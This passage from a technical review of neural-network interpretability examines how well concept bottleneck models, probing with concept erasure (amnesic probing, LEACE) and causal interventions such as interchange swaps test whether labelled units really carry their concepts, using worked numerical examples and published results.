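| A set to 0 | max(0, 0.95) = 0.95, "crow" | max(0, 0.03) = 0.03, "not crow" |
| B set to 0 | max(0.95, 0) = 0.95, "crow" | max(0.03, 0) = 0.03, "not crow" |
| Both set to 0 | 0, "not crow" | 0, "not crow" |

Setting either copy to zero or to the average value, 0.49, changes no answers, although the output depends entirely on wing colour. Resampling can reveal this dependence. If A's value on a swan photograph is replaced with its value on a crow photograph, the larger number becomes 0.95 and the answer changes. But with three copies and a majority vote, replacing a single copy can't change any answer. A null result from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

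Redundancy is likely in the bird data even without a side channel. Marcou and colleagues note that two of the attributes, breast colour and underparts colour, may depend strongly on each other. Removing one of the 112 attribute units may therefore leave most species easy to identify.

A network can also have backup components that matter mainly after others fail. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has some among its attention heads, which move information between words. For sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", researchers had already identified the heads that help the model predict "Mary". These include name mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup name mover heads. Makelov and colleagues warn that this backup behaviour is a problem for methods that change one component at a time, so they changed whole groups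 of heads with a shared role.

### Removing a concept from a whole layer

Another way to deal with copies is to remove a property from every value in a layer. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. It tested whether BERT used properties that probes could recover from its last layer, such as whether a word is a noun.

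Their method starts with a linear probe for the property. If the probe's weights are w and the activations are h, the researchers remove the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now w·h′ = 0 for this word and every other word, so the probe can't distinguish them. The property may still be detectable along a different direction, so the researchers trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did no more than one point better than always guessing the most common class. With many classes, each round removes one direction per class.

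Removing any directions from a layer could lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the table, "targeted" means removal of the probes' directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
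|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

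Removing phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction, which makes them the clearest case of information that a probe can recover but the model doesn't need at that point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers instead.

The study found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance. With only six properties, this is weak evidence, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing, but it depends on the setting, since removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point when BERT had to predict hidden words.

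As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the later layers. This should have restored the original accuracy if the removal had destroyed only the labelled property. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

### Removing too much or too little

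Kumar, Tan and Sharma objected in 2022 that removing a trained probe's directions can destroy other features or leave the concept behind. Both can happen at once. Let the first of two hidden values be 1 for black wings and −1 otherwise, and let the second do the same for a crow's beak. If the two usually agree in the training photographs, a probe for wings might settle on the direction (0.8, 0.6), which uses the beak as supporting evidence. After a researcher removes that direction, these values remain:

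| Bird | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings, crow's beak | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) |
| Black wings, other beak | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) |
| Other wings, crow's beak | (−1, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) |
| Other wings, other beak | (−1, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) |

A later layer that relies on the beak value now receives 0.16 for an ordinary crow instead of 1. Each of the four kinds of bird still has a different pair of values, so a flexible enough layer could compute the wing colour.

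Later methods try to remove less. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average for all the other classes. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) provably removes all linear information about the concept. The idea behind the proof, which Makelov and colleagues restate, is that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activations.

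That guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If wings and beak agree in 87.5% of the photographs and each feature is present in half of them, the average activations of black-winged and other birds differ by (2, 1.5), which is parallel to (0.8, 0.6). The removal in the table then makes the two averages equal, so no linear classifier can recover wing colour, but a nonlinear one still can. Linear erasure is therefore better suited to a concept bottleneck model whose label predictor is a single linear layer than to the middle of a deep network.

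*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table shows word accuracy after targeted removal and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
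|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the probes' directions for two of the three properties, so the original method failed the control. This may be partly because so many directions were removed. BERT's layer has 768 values per word, and matching the probes meant removing 779 random directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine part of speech. Removing that many random directions erases all or nearly all of the layer, while the probes' directions probably overlapped and left more of it intact.

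The newer methods removed only 12 to 45 directions and passed the control every time. They also changed the conclusions. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 85 points with repeated probes but only 7 with LEACE, and fine part of speech became the most important of the three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties with either newer method, compared with 87% to 97% with repeated probes.

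BERT seems to use this information, though much less than the 2020 figures suggest. However, the random control is now rather easy to pass, because removing 45 arbitrary directions out of 768 hardly affects anything. A stricter control would remove 45 directions with as much activation variance as the targeted ones.

### Labelled features in a language model

The study by Makelov and colleagues tests both necessity and sufficiency, using the sentences about Mary and John. They described each sentence with three attributes: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. To get a feature for "the next name is Mary", they averaged a head's activations over sentences where this is true and subtracted the average over all sentences. They then approximated each activation a as

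â = overall average + next-name feature + repeated-name feature + order feature

These features are closer to probes than to supervised units, because computing them doesn't change GPT-2. They show how much of an existing computation a few labelled concepts can account for.

The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This measure can detect an effect too small to change the answer. The difference averaged about 3.3. For the sufficiency test, they replaced a with â in a group of heads and divided the new logit difference by the original one. A score of 1 means the three attributes preserved all the performance.

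For the necessity test, they removed the labelled features and kept the rest, replacing a with the overall average plus (a − â). If the leftover part is useless for the task, this should do as much damage as replacing a with the overall average alone. With D for the logit difference, the score is

1 − |D(features removed) − D(average only)| / |D(original) − D(average only)|

Suppose the logit difference falls from 3.3 to 0.3 when only the average is kept, and to 0.6 when the features are removed. The score is then 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9, so the leftover part accounts for about a tenth of the lost performance.

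Makelov and colleagues report that the labelled features did well on both tests. The features could have failed, since describing each sentence by its first, second and third names also seems natural but approximated the model's behaviour poorly. But both tests evaluate all the features together, so they can't show that any single feature has the right name. They also leave the rest of the network running, so "sufficient" means only that the features can replace those heads.

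To test features individually, the researchers subtracted the feature for one name and added the feature for another. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did when they copied in the real activations from a sentence containing the new name. In the 2024 version of the paper, the predictions matched more than 80% of the time for every attribute. This is weak evidence for the repeated name, because the predictions mostly matched even without an edit.

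The same tests gave mixed results for sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did well on necessity and sufficiency, while those trained on general web text did not. In the 2024 version, researchers often had to change 32 or more features in the web-text autoencoders to control the output noticeably, but only had to swap one feature for another in the labelled set. The task-trained autoencoders also controlled the output less well than the labelled features did, partly because the researchers had not tuned them carefully. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tuned task-trained autoencoders more carefully and tried newer designs in a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*. Swapping two features in these autoencoders came close to matching the labelled features. The autoencoders did worse when the researchers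 had to choose features by their apparent meaning instead of picking whichever worked best for each sentence.

At one head, comparison with the labelled features also showed that the autoencoders missed most of the repeated names, even though these mattered about as much as the next names. Removing either one there changed the logit difference by about 0.5. At the best setting, an autoencoder had a reasonably matching feature for 85% of the next names but only 10% of the repeated ones. The next-name features were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found more features for repeated names.

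Makelov and colleagues repeated the edit in a smaller model trained on children's stories. The prompts described a child who loved an animal and a sport and ended "really loved both". After they swapped the labelled feature for the animal, the new animal scored highest of the six possible animals in 73% of cases, compared with 77% when they copied in real activations. Accuracy for the sport was 83%, close to its original 86%. Swapping up to eight features of an autoencoder trained on the stories did not achieve the full effect.

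These results are good evidence that a network can use labelled concepts in roughly the way their names suggest. But the main task is narrow, its sentences follow templates, and the researchers already knew which attributes the model used.

### Turning off the side channel

The sufficiency test for a concept bottleneck model with a side channel is to disable the side channel and measure how well the supervised units perform alone. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc model, the concepts alone retained about three-quarters of the accuracy on CIFAR-100. This figure is easy to interpret because the researchers trained the concept part first.

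When a model's parts are trained together, the label predictor may never have worked without a side channel, so a test that removes the side channel needs something to put in its place. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replace the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the photograph. In the simplest version, they average the model's predictions over side-channel values from the training set, which is a form of resampling. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same after the replacement.

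They estimate the score from n test images and bound its error with

P(|measured score − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The paper gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a measured score of 60% on 1,000 images. But its formula gives about 56% to 64%, and the narrower interval would require about 4,600 images.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on celebrity faces and on adding handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, which means they relied heavily on their side channels. They did so even on the digit task, where the concepts contain all the necessary information, and even when their label predictors could have computed the sum from the concepts alone.

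Removing the side channel can reduce accuracy even when the concepts contain all the information needed. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor can't compute this from the two concept values. But if one side-channel value is 1 when only the first concept is present and another is 1 when only the second is, the predictor can add them to get the right answer. This side channel adds no information beyond the two concepts, but the model fails without it. On digit addition, models with this limitation were accurate when they depended on the side channel and very inaccurate when they didn't.

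To reduce dependence on the side channel, Debot and Marra added a training penalty for differences between the predictions made with and without it. With the side channel on, a model with a linear label predictor was 84.75% accurate on the face data when trained with the penalty and 84.94% accurate when trained without it. The penalty moved much of the weight from unlabelled values to concepts such as "gray hair". At least for this task, a model can rely much less on its side channel with almost no loss of accuracy.

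The independence score can be misleading because it measures agreement, not accuracy. If only 5% of photographs show crows, a model that always answers "not a crow" when its side channel is off will still agree with its original answers about 95% of the time. Researchers should also report accuracy with the side channel off, which would expose this problem.

Good accuracy with the side channel off can also mislead if the supervised units leak. The penalty discourages the model from using the side channel, but under joint training the task loss can push the missing information into soft concept values instead. Debot and Marra assume that designers have already dealt with leakage. That is a substantial assumption for celebrity faces, where Debole and colleagues found that supervised units carried gender information that none of the labels contained.

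One safeguard is to compare the result with that of a predictor trained on the true concept labels. Marcou and colleagues train a linear predictor as a reference for models given deliberately incomplete sets of concepts, keeping 22 of 112 concepts for birds and 9 of 85 for animals. If the supervised units alone do much better than a sufficiently flexible predictor given the true labels, they are probably leaking information beyond those labels.

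## Causal tests: what happens when the unit's value is changed

Removing the black-wings unit can show that the output depends on it, but not that it does so in the way the unit's name suggests. To test that, researchers have to set the unit to a chosen value, run the rest of the network, and compare the new output with a prediction they made beforehand.

### Correcting concepts at test time

The most common version of this test replaces predicted concepts with their true labels. Researchers run a bird model on held-out photographs, replace one concept, and let the label predictor recompute the species. They then replace a second concept, a third, and so on. Plotting task accuracy against the number of replaced concepts gives an intervention curve, which should rise if the label predictor uses the concepts as their names suggest.

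A unit that represents a probability is set to 0 or 1. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so Espinosa Zarlenga sets units that represent logits to +5 or −5, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007. The 112 bird attributes form 28 groups of alternatives, such as the possible wing colours. He corrects all the attributes in a group together, because changing only one could give a bird two incompatible colours.

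Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee and bird datasets. Correcting some of the models' concept mistakes raised accuracy substantially, above that of a standard network. The gain depended on how they had trained the model. Parisini and colleagues note that the same study found poor results when the concept loss had a low weight. Independently trained models have an advantage because full correction gives the label predictor exactly the kind of input it was trained on.

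A flat curve is harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues' two-branch network would produce one because its output doesn't depend on the concept branch. But a model that uses its concepts might also produce one if it already predicts nearly all of them correctly. At 97% concept accuracy, correcting all the concepts changes the rounded value of only about 3 of a bird's 112 attributes.

### Adding wrong values

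In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) extended the test by also writing in wrong values. If a model uses its concepts, right values should raise its accuracy and wrong values should lower it. Wrong values are useful when the model makes few concept mistakes, because they change every concept, while right values change only the mistaken ones.

One study compared three models on images of birds, animals and celebrity faces. The first was a standard bottleneck model, and the second was a concept embedding model, which passes a vector for each concept. The third was a standard model with an extra penalty that encouraged its image filters to form groups with similar activations. On the birds, setting concepts to their correct values improved the third model's accuracy nearly as much as the standard model's, and improved the embedding model's less. When every concept was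 set to a wrong value, the third model also lost more accuracy than the embedding model. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

Huang and colleagues link a strong response to concept integrity, which they score as high when each group of filters mainly serves one concept and each concept's filters are mostly in one group. The link looks doubtful, because the standard model seems to have gained at least as much from being given the correct values as the model with grouped filters, despite a lower integrity score on every dataset. On the faces, its score was the lowest of all three models (0.341, against 0.367 for the embedding model and 0.403 for the grouped one). A simpler explanation is that the standard and grouped models pass one number per concept, so an edit replaces everything the unit carries, whereas an edited vector can still contain other information about the photograph.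 Each curve also comes from a single training run, and the researchers describe their claims as associative.

The two-sided test is still better than correction alone, but predicting only that accuracy will fall is rather unspecific. Schmalwasser and colleagues' label predictors worked well on random directions with meaningless names, and scrambling those inputs would presumably have ruined their accuracy too. If wrong values reduce accuracy, the output depends on the units, but the units may still not represent what they are named for. A more demanding test would be to predict which wrong answer the network gives.

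### When the right value does harm

The made-up unit from earlier outputs 0.97 for crows, 0.91 for blackbirds, 0.08 for sparrows and 0.03 for swans. A label predictor picks the species whose value is nearest to the unit's output, so it identifies all four correctly. If someone then sets the output to exactly 1 for the two black-winged birds and 0 for the other two, the predictor labels blackbirds as crows and sparrows as swans, because 0.97 is the value nearest to 1 and 0.03 is the value nearest to 0. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every original output already rounded to the correct 0 or 1.

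The correction erased the leaked information that the label predictor relied on. Parisini and colleagues consider this a serious danger in medicine. In their cancer example, a tumour grade secretly encodes whether the cancer has spread, so a clinician who corrects the grade would change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

They measure the problem with an intervention score:

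score = accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts − accuracy of the tested model after full correction

Both accuracies use the same kind of label predictor, so the score doesn't penalise a model for having a predictor too simple for the task. The table compares pairs of models that look almost identical before anyone edits them.

| Task | Concept values | λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
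|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | Probabilities | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Artificial table of numbers | Logits | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Simple 2D shapes | Logits | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| Simple 2D shapes | Logits | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

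Both models in the last pair have perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, but when every concept is set to its true value, one of them is 67 percentage points less accurate than a predictor trained on true concepts.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task leakage score and this intervention score ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, and it was 0.72 for the bird dataset. All eight correlations were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the intervention score unexplained, so leakage is probably not the only thing that determines how a model responds to correction.

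As Parisini and colleagues say, a good response doesn't rule out leakage. The unit in the four-bird model clearly leaks, but the model's intervention score is 0 because a predictor trained on the true wing labels also identifies only half the birds. Parisini and colleagues also say that a poor response always indicates leakage, which seems too strong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, point out that correcting one of two correlated concepts can create a combination of values unlike those in the label predictor's training data. The predictor's accuracy could then fall even if neither unit leaks.

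### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the labelled concepts are incomplete, because a model restricted to them can't be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it satisfies both sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the model retains the information about the output that the concept labels lack. Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the output lies in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

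To encourage this, he adds a loss for the fully corrected case. Let c be the true concept labels and r(x) whatever information about the photograph remains after someone has corrected every concept. The added loss is

L_int = L_Y(f(c, r(x)), y)

so the label predictor must identify the species from the true concepts and the remaining information together. If corrections leave r(x) alone and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest average loss it can reach is

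H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The concept labels fix the first term on the right, so the only way to reduce the loss further is to put more of the missing information into R. This establishes sufficiency. He hypothesises localisation but does not prove it. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is probably simpler than storing the same concept again elsewhere.

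His main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. He compared an independent model with a hybrid model, which had 22 supervised units and a side channel of 500 unlabelled values. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Top-five weights shared with the independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.6% | 0.939 | 4.45 (second training run) |
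| Hybrid, trained with L_int | 73.3% | 0.937 | 4.31 |
| Hybrid, trained without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

Correcting a large hybrid model's concepts did not make it more accurate when it was trained without the added loss, but with the loss, accuracy rose with corrections and soon exceeded the accuracy the independent model reached after full correction. The loss also fixed the same problem in jointly trained models that pass logits and in concept embedding models trained without random corrections. Similar trends appeared on four other datasets, although training on one of them, which had 717 kinds of scene and about 20 photographs of each, also involved switching off 75% of the unlabelled values at random to keep the model from memorising examples.

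These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections useless. He is also right to complain that critics call leaky models "uninterpretable" without naming a measurement that could prove them wrong. But the experiments address Parisini and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because their main concern is extra information inside the number that a correction overwrites. In the hybrid model, the extra information can sit in the side channel, which correcting the black-wings unit does not change.

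Espinosa Zarlenga's own results support that worry. He trained joint models on the animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts labelled, using one number per concept and the added loss. They began with higher accuracy than the independent model, then lost accuracy as he started correcting their concepts. On this evidence, correction depends on whether the extra information remains after the edit. It remains in a side channel, and it can also remain in a concept embedding model, where the edit selects one of two vectors computed from the photograph.

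The comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks. It covers only the five largest weights for each species, and 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. A weight's size also depends on the scale of the value it multiplies. The hybrid model's advantage of almost 26 points must come largely from information that the 22 labels don't contain. Its five most heavily weighted concepts could therefore be the same as the independent model's and still account for much less of its answer.

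He replies that partial explanations are useful, which is hard to deny, and that with incomplete concepts even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But this comparison seems mistaken if the aim is to explain the model faithfully. Although a hard, independently trained model with 22 concepts can't account for everything that makes a bird a crow, its 22 values completely determine its own output. The hybrid model is more accurate, but its explanation covers less of its output.

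Another of his experiments suggests that units can pass a correction test without being trained to predict their concepts. He chose 22 hidden units in an ordinary network and wrote the true concept labels into them while training with L_int, but used no concept loss to reward them for matching the labels. Correcting these units still improved the trained network's accuracy. Without correction, they predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, well below the supervised units' 0.94.

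He takes this as evidence that L_int encourages localisation, and it probably is. But a rising curve is weak evidence of what a unit normally encodes, because it measures how the rest of the network responds to values that people write into the unit. A network can learn to treat a written-in 1 as "black wings" even if the value it computes itself predicts wing colour only moderately well.

### The objections he sets aside

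Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leaked information can include shortcuts, cues that predict the answer in the training data for the wrong reasons. For example, if most of the crows in the data were photographed on lawns, the unlabelled values might encode grass. The model could then fail on crows photographed elsewhere. In a model that makes decisions about people, a similar shortcut could lead to unfair decisions or violate people's privacy. He also mentions evidence that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new inputs differ from the training data.

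He calls these concerns legitimate but doesn't try to answer them, because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is a reasonable way to divide up research topics, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model. Seeing 22 sensible concepts could make her less likely to suspect a shortcut such as the grass than if she had no explanation. L_int rewards any information that improves the training answers, including shortcuts, and a good intervention curve on similar photographs wouldn't reveal them.

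### Correcting only some of the concepts

Few users will check every concept in a model with dozens or hundreds of them, so Verghese and colleagues studied what happens when only some are corrected. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average task loss above its level with no corrections. A higher loss means the model's probabilities are worse on average, though its answers may all stay the same.

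They prove that approximate sufficiency and exact localisation don't rule out harm. In an example of their construction, the correct output is C + 3U, where C is a labelled yes-or-no concept and U is an unlabelled one. The supervised unit holds Ĉ, the network's estimate of C. The side channel holds Z, which is 0 when U equals Ĉ and 1 when it doesn't. The label predictor recovers U from Z and Ĉ, then outputs Ĉ + 3U.

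Take a case where C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct output is 1:

- The unit wrongly outputs 0. Because U is also 0, Z is 0. The predictor correctly recovers U = 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1.
- Someone corrects the unit to 1 and leaves Z at 0. The predictor now recovers U = 1 and outputs 1 + 3 = 4, which is off by 3.

The correction fixed the concept but broke the code that the side channel used to store the other fact. Replacing the 3 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large. Localisation holds exactly here, but sufficiency falls short by an amount that depends on the unit's error rate, about 0.08 bits at a rate of 1%.

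This warning is useful, but it contradicts the earlier paper less than it might seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that no property of the representations alone could guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. Training with L_int would also favor storing U directly in this network, because that would remove all of the error after full correction. Experiments would have to show whether real networks learn to do this.

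In the bird experiments, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from 312 attributes labelled on individual photographs. They trained hybrid models on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without any added loss term, full correction raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, which trains for the fully corrected case, full correction lowered the task loss by 0.0019, as intended. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful stage.

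They then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss:

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

They let this penalty change only the side channel and the label predictor, so that the network would not lower it by distorting its concept predictions. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. Species accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both.

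The average harm behind the 91.2% figure is small. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting value at any stage, however slightly. The largest rise during partial correction averaged only 0.0054 with L_int alone, and 0.0004 with the penalty as well. If the task loss is the usual −ln p, a rise of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering a probability of 0.800 to about 0.796. But these are averages over many photographs, and they can hide serious harm in a few cases, which would matter more to a radiologist assessing a single patient.

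Incomplete concepts made harm more common in both the bird experiments and the artificial tasks. In the artificial tasks, 84% of the correction orders were harmful when the researchers used neither loss. They suggest that the label predictor learns to depend on the usual relationship between the concept values and the side channel, including the usual mistakes, and that editing one without the other breaks that relationship.

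### Taking the new value from another input

Unlike a correction, which uses a value that a person supplies, an interchange intervention uses one that the network computed on another input, so it tests the effects of the network's own values.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The designers have trained one hidden unit to match a + b. Their hypothesis is that the network follows a two-step algorithm: compute S = a + b, store it in that unit, then output S + c. The test has three steps:

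1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The unit's value is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 1, 0). The unit's value is 5 and the output is also 5.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the unit with the 5 from the source run. Leave everything else alone.

The algorithm predicts 5 + 3 = 8. Neither input has 8 as its ordinary answer, so the network can't get it by repeating one of them. Other networks with the same ordinary outputs would give different results:

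| How the network works | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The unit holds a + b, and the output is the unit's value plus c | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| The output does not depend on the unit | 6 |
| A second copy of a + b exists elsewhere, and the output uses the average of the two | (5 + 3)/2 + 3 = 7 |
| The unit leaks, holding a + b + c/10, and the output is its value plus 0.9c | 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 |

The last network outputs 7.7 because the swap also transfers the leaked part of the source's value. A researcher who rounded outputs to the nearest whole number would count this as a success.

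Swapping a unit's value between two inputs with the same concept label is a particularly good check for leakage. A crow and a blackbird both have black wings, so exchanging their black-wings values should change nothing. But in the four-bird model, writing the blackbird's 0.91 into the crow's run changes the answer to "blackbird".

For addition, the algorithm determines the correct output after every swap. Birds are harder because no species is a crow with a swan's wings, so researchers need a rule for what the network should output for such a combination. They could use a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the test would then measure agreement with that predictor, even where it is wrong.

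### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers summarise many swaps by their interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = number of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's / total number of swaps

An IIA of 100% means that the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction in every swap tested. Lower values are hard to judge without a baseline, because a network can pass some swaps without using the unit. This happens, for example, when the source and the base have the same value of a + b, since the algorithm then predicts no change.

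With random digits from 0 to 9, two pairs have the same sum 6.7% of the time, so an unused unit would have an IIA of about 7%. For a yes-or-no concept, its IIA would be at least 50% if the concept is true of half the inputs, and at least 82% if it is true of a tenth of them. Most bird attributes are absent from most birds, so a high IIA for one of them could mean very little. A fairer test would report results separately for swaps that should change the output and swaps that shouldn't.

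The score also depends on how many variables each test changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes IIA as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. A common choice for the interventions is to swap each of the algorithm's variables with probability p. Setting p to 0.1 tests mild changes and setting it to 0.5 tests severe ones, so the two scores support different claims. With ten variables, about 35% of the tests swap nothing at p = 0.1, compared with 0.1% at p = 0.5. The network passes a test with no swaps whenever it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

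IIA estimates also have sampling error. By the bound Asiaee uses, about 740 random swaps are enough to estimate an IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, but only if the researcher chooses the number beforehand. Stopping when the score looks good can produce a misleading result, so he also gives wider intervals that remain valid under constant checking. Researchers can also sample likely failures more heavily and then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original distribution.

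### An illusion of control

A swap can also produce the predicted output for a misleading reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how this can happen with swaps along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many hidden values. Researchers usually edit a direction when nobody has assigned the concept to a unit.

Their basic argument carries over to the addition network. Suppose three hidden values behave as follows, where S is again a + b:

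- h₁ always equals S, but the output does not depend on it.
- h₂ is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but the output would rise by 2 for every unit of it.
- h₃ always equals S, and the output depends on it.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃ + c. The values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (3, 0, 3) on the base input and (5, 0, 5) on the source input. A researcher replaces the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which weights h₁ and h₂ equally, with the source's. The source's component exceeds the base's by (1, 1, 0), so the edited values are (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, as the algorithm predicts.

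But the edit didn't change h₃, which produces the ordinary answers. It used differences in h₁, which normally has no effect, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 6. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion and found examples in language models, including GPT-2 Small when predicting "Mary" or "John".

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions.

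The addition example shows why this is hard to settle. The part of (S, 0, S) that lies along the chosen direction is (S/2, S/2, 0), and it contributes 2 × S/2 = S to the output. The remaining part is (S/2, −S/2, S), which contributes −S + S = 0. On this description, the direction accounts for all of the output and h₃ for none of it. The pathway therefore counts as dormant only if h₁, h₂ and h₃ are treated as the network's real parts. That is reasonable if each is a separate unit with its own nonlinear function, but less obvious in layers where any set of directions could equally well be treated as the parts.

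The debate is a reason to be wary of directions found by searching for the largest effect. Supervised units are less at risk because the designers choose one position in advance, and an edit to a single number can't combine h₁ with h₂. But if a later layer responds only when a unit exceeds 3, and the unit never exceeds 2 on real inputs, writing 5 into the unit will change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. An interchange intervention avoids this because its values come from real inputs, though it can still create unfamiliar combinations of values.

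### Maps that can fit any algorithm

When nobody has assigned S to a unit, researchers have to find where the network stores it. They fit an alignment map, a function that translates the network's hidden values into the algorithm's variables and back. To swap S, they translate the hidden values, replace S, and translate the result back.

A map like this can do the computation itself. Suppose the hidden layer only holds a, b and c, and the next layer adds b and c before adding a, so the network never computes a + b. A map that turns (a, b, c) into (a + b, b, c) would turn the base input (1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 3). Replacing the first value with the source's a + b, which is 5, gives (5, 2, 3), and translating back gives a = 5 − 2 = 3. The next layer then receives (3, 2, 3), and the network outputs 8. Every swap will succeed, so the IIA is 100% for an algorithm that the network doesn't follow.

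That map uses only addition and subtraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. In one experiment, maps reached 100% IIA on the "Mary" and "John" task with language models whose weights were still random, so the models could not do the task. A perfect IIA with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence about the network. Most studies restrict the map to be linear, which is justified only if networks encode their variables linearly.

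A unit fixed in advance largely avoids this problem. The concept loss ties S to one position before anyone runs a swap, and the researcher copies the number at that position. The researcher fits no map, so a high IIA has to come from the network's own behaviour. In the network that adds b and c first, a unit trained separately to match a + b would fail the test because the output would stay at 6.

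Researchers lose some of this protection if they try many layers, thresholds and pairs of inputs and then report the best score, or if they search within a concept's vector for the direction with the highest IIA. Both practices bring back some of the freedom that a flexible map provides. If the network's training included interchange interventions, only swaps it was not trained on provide a real test.

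## Training the causal role as well as the value

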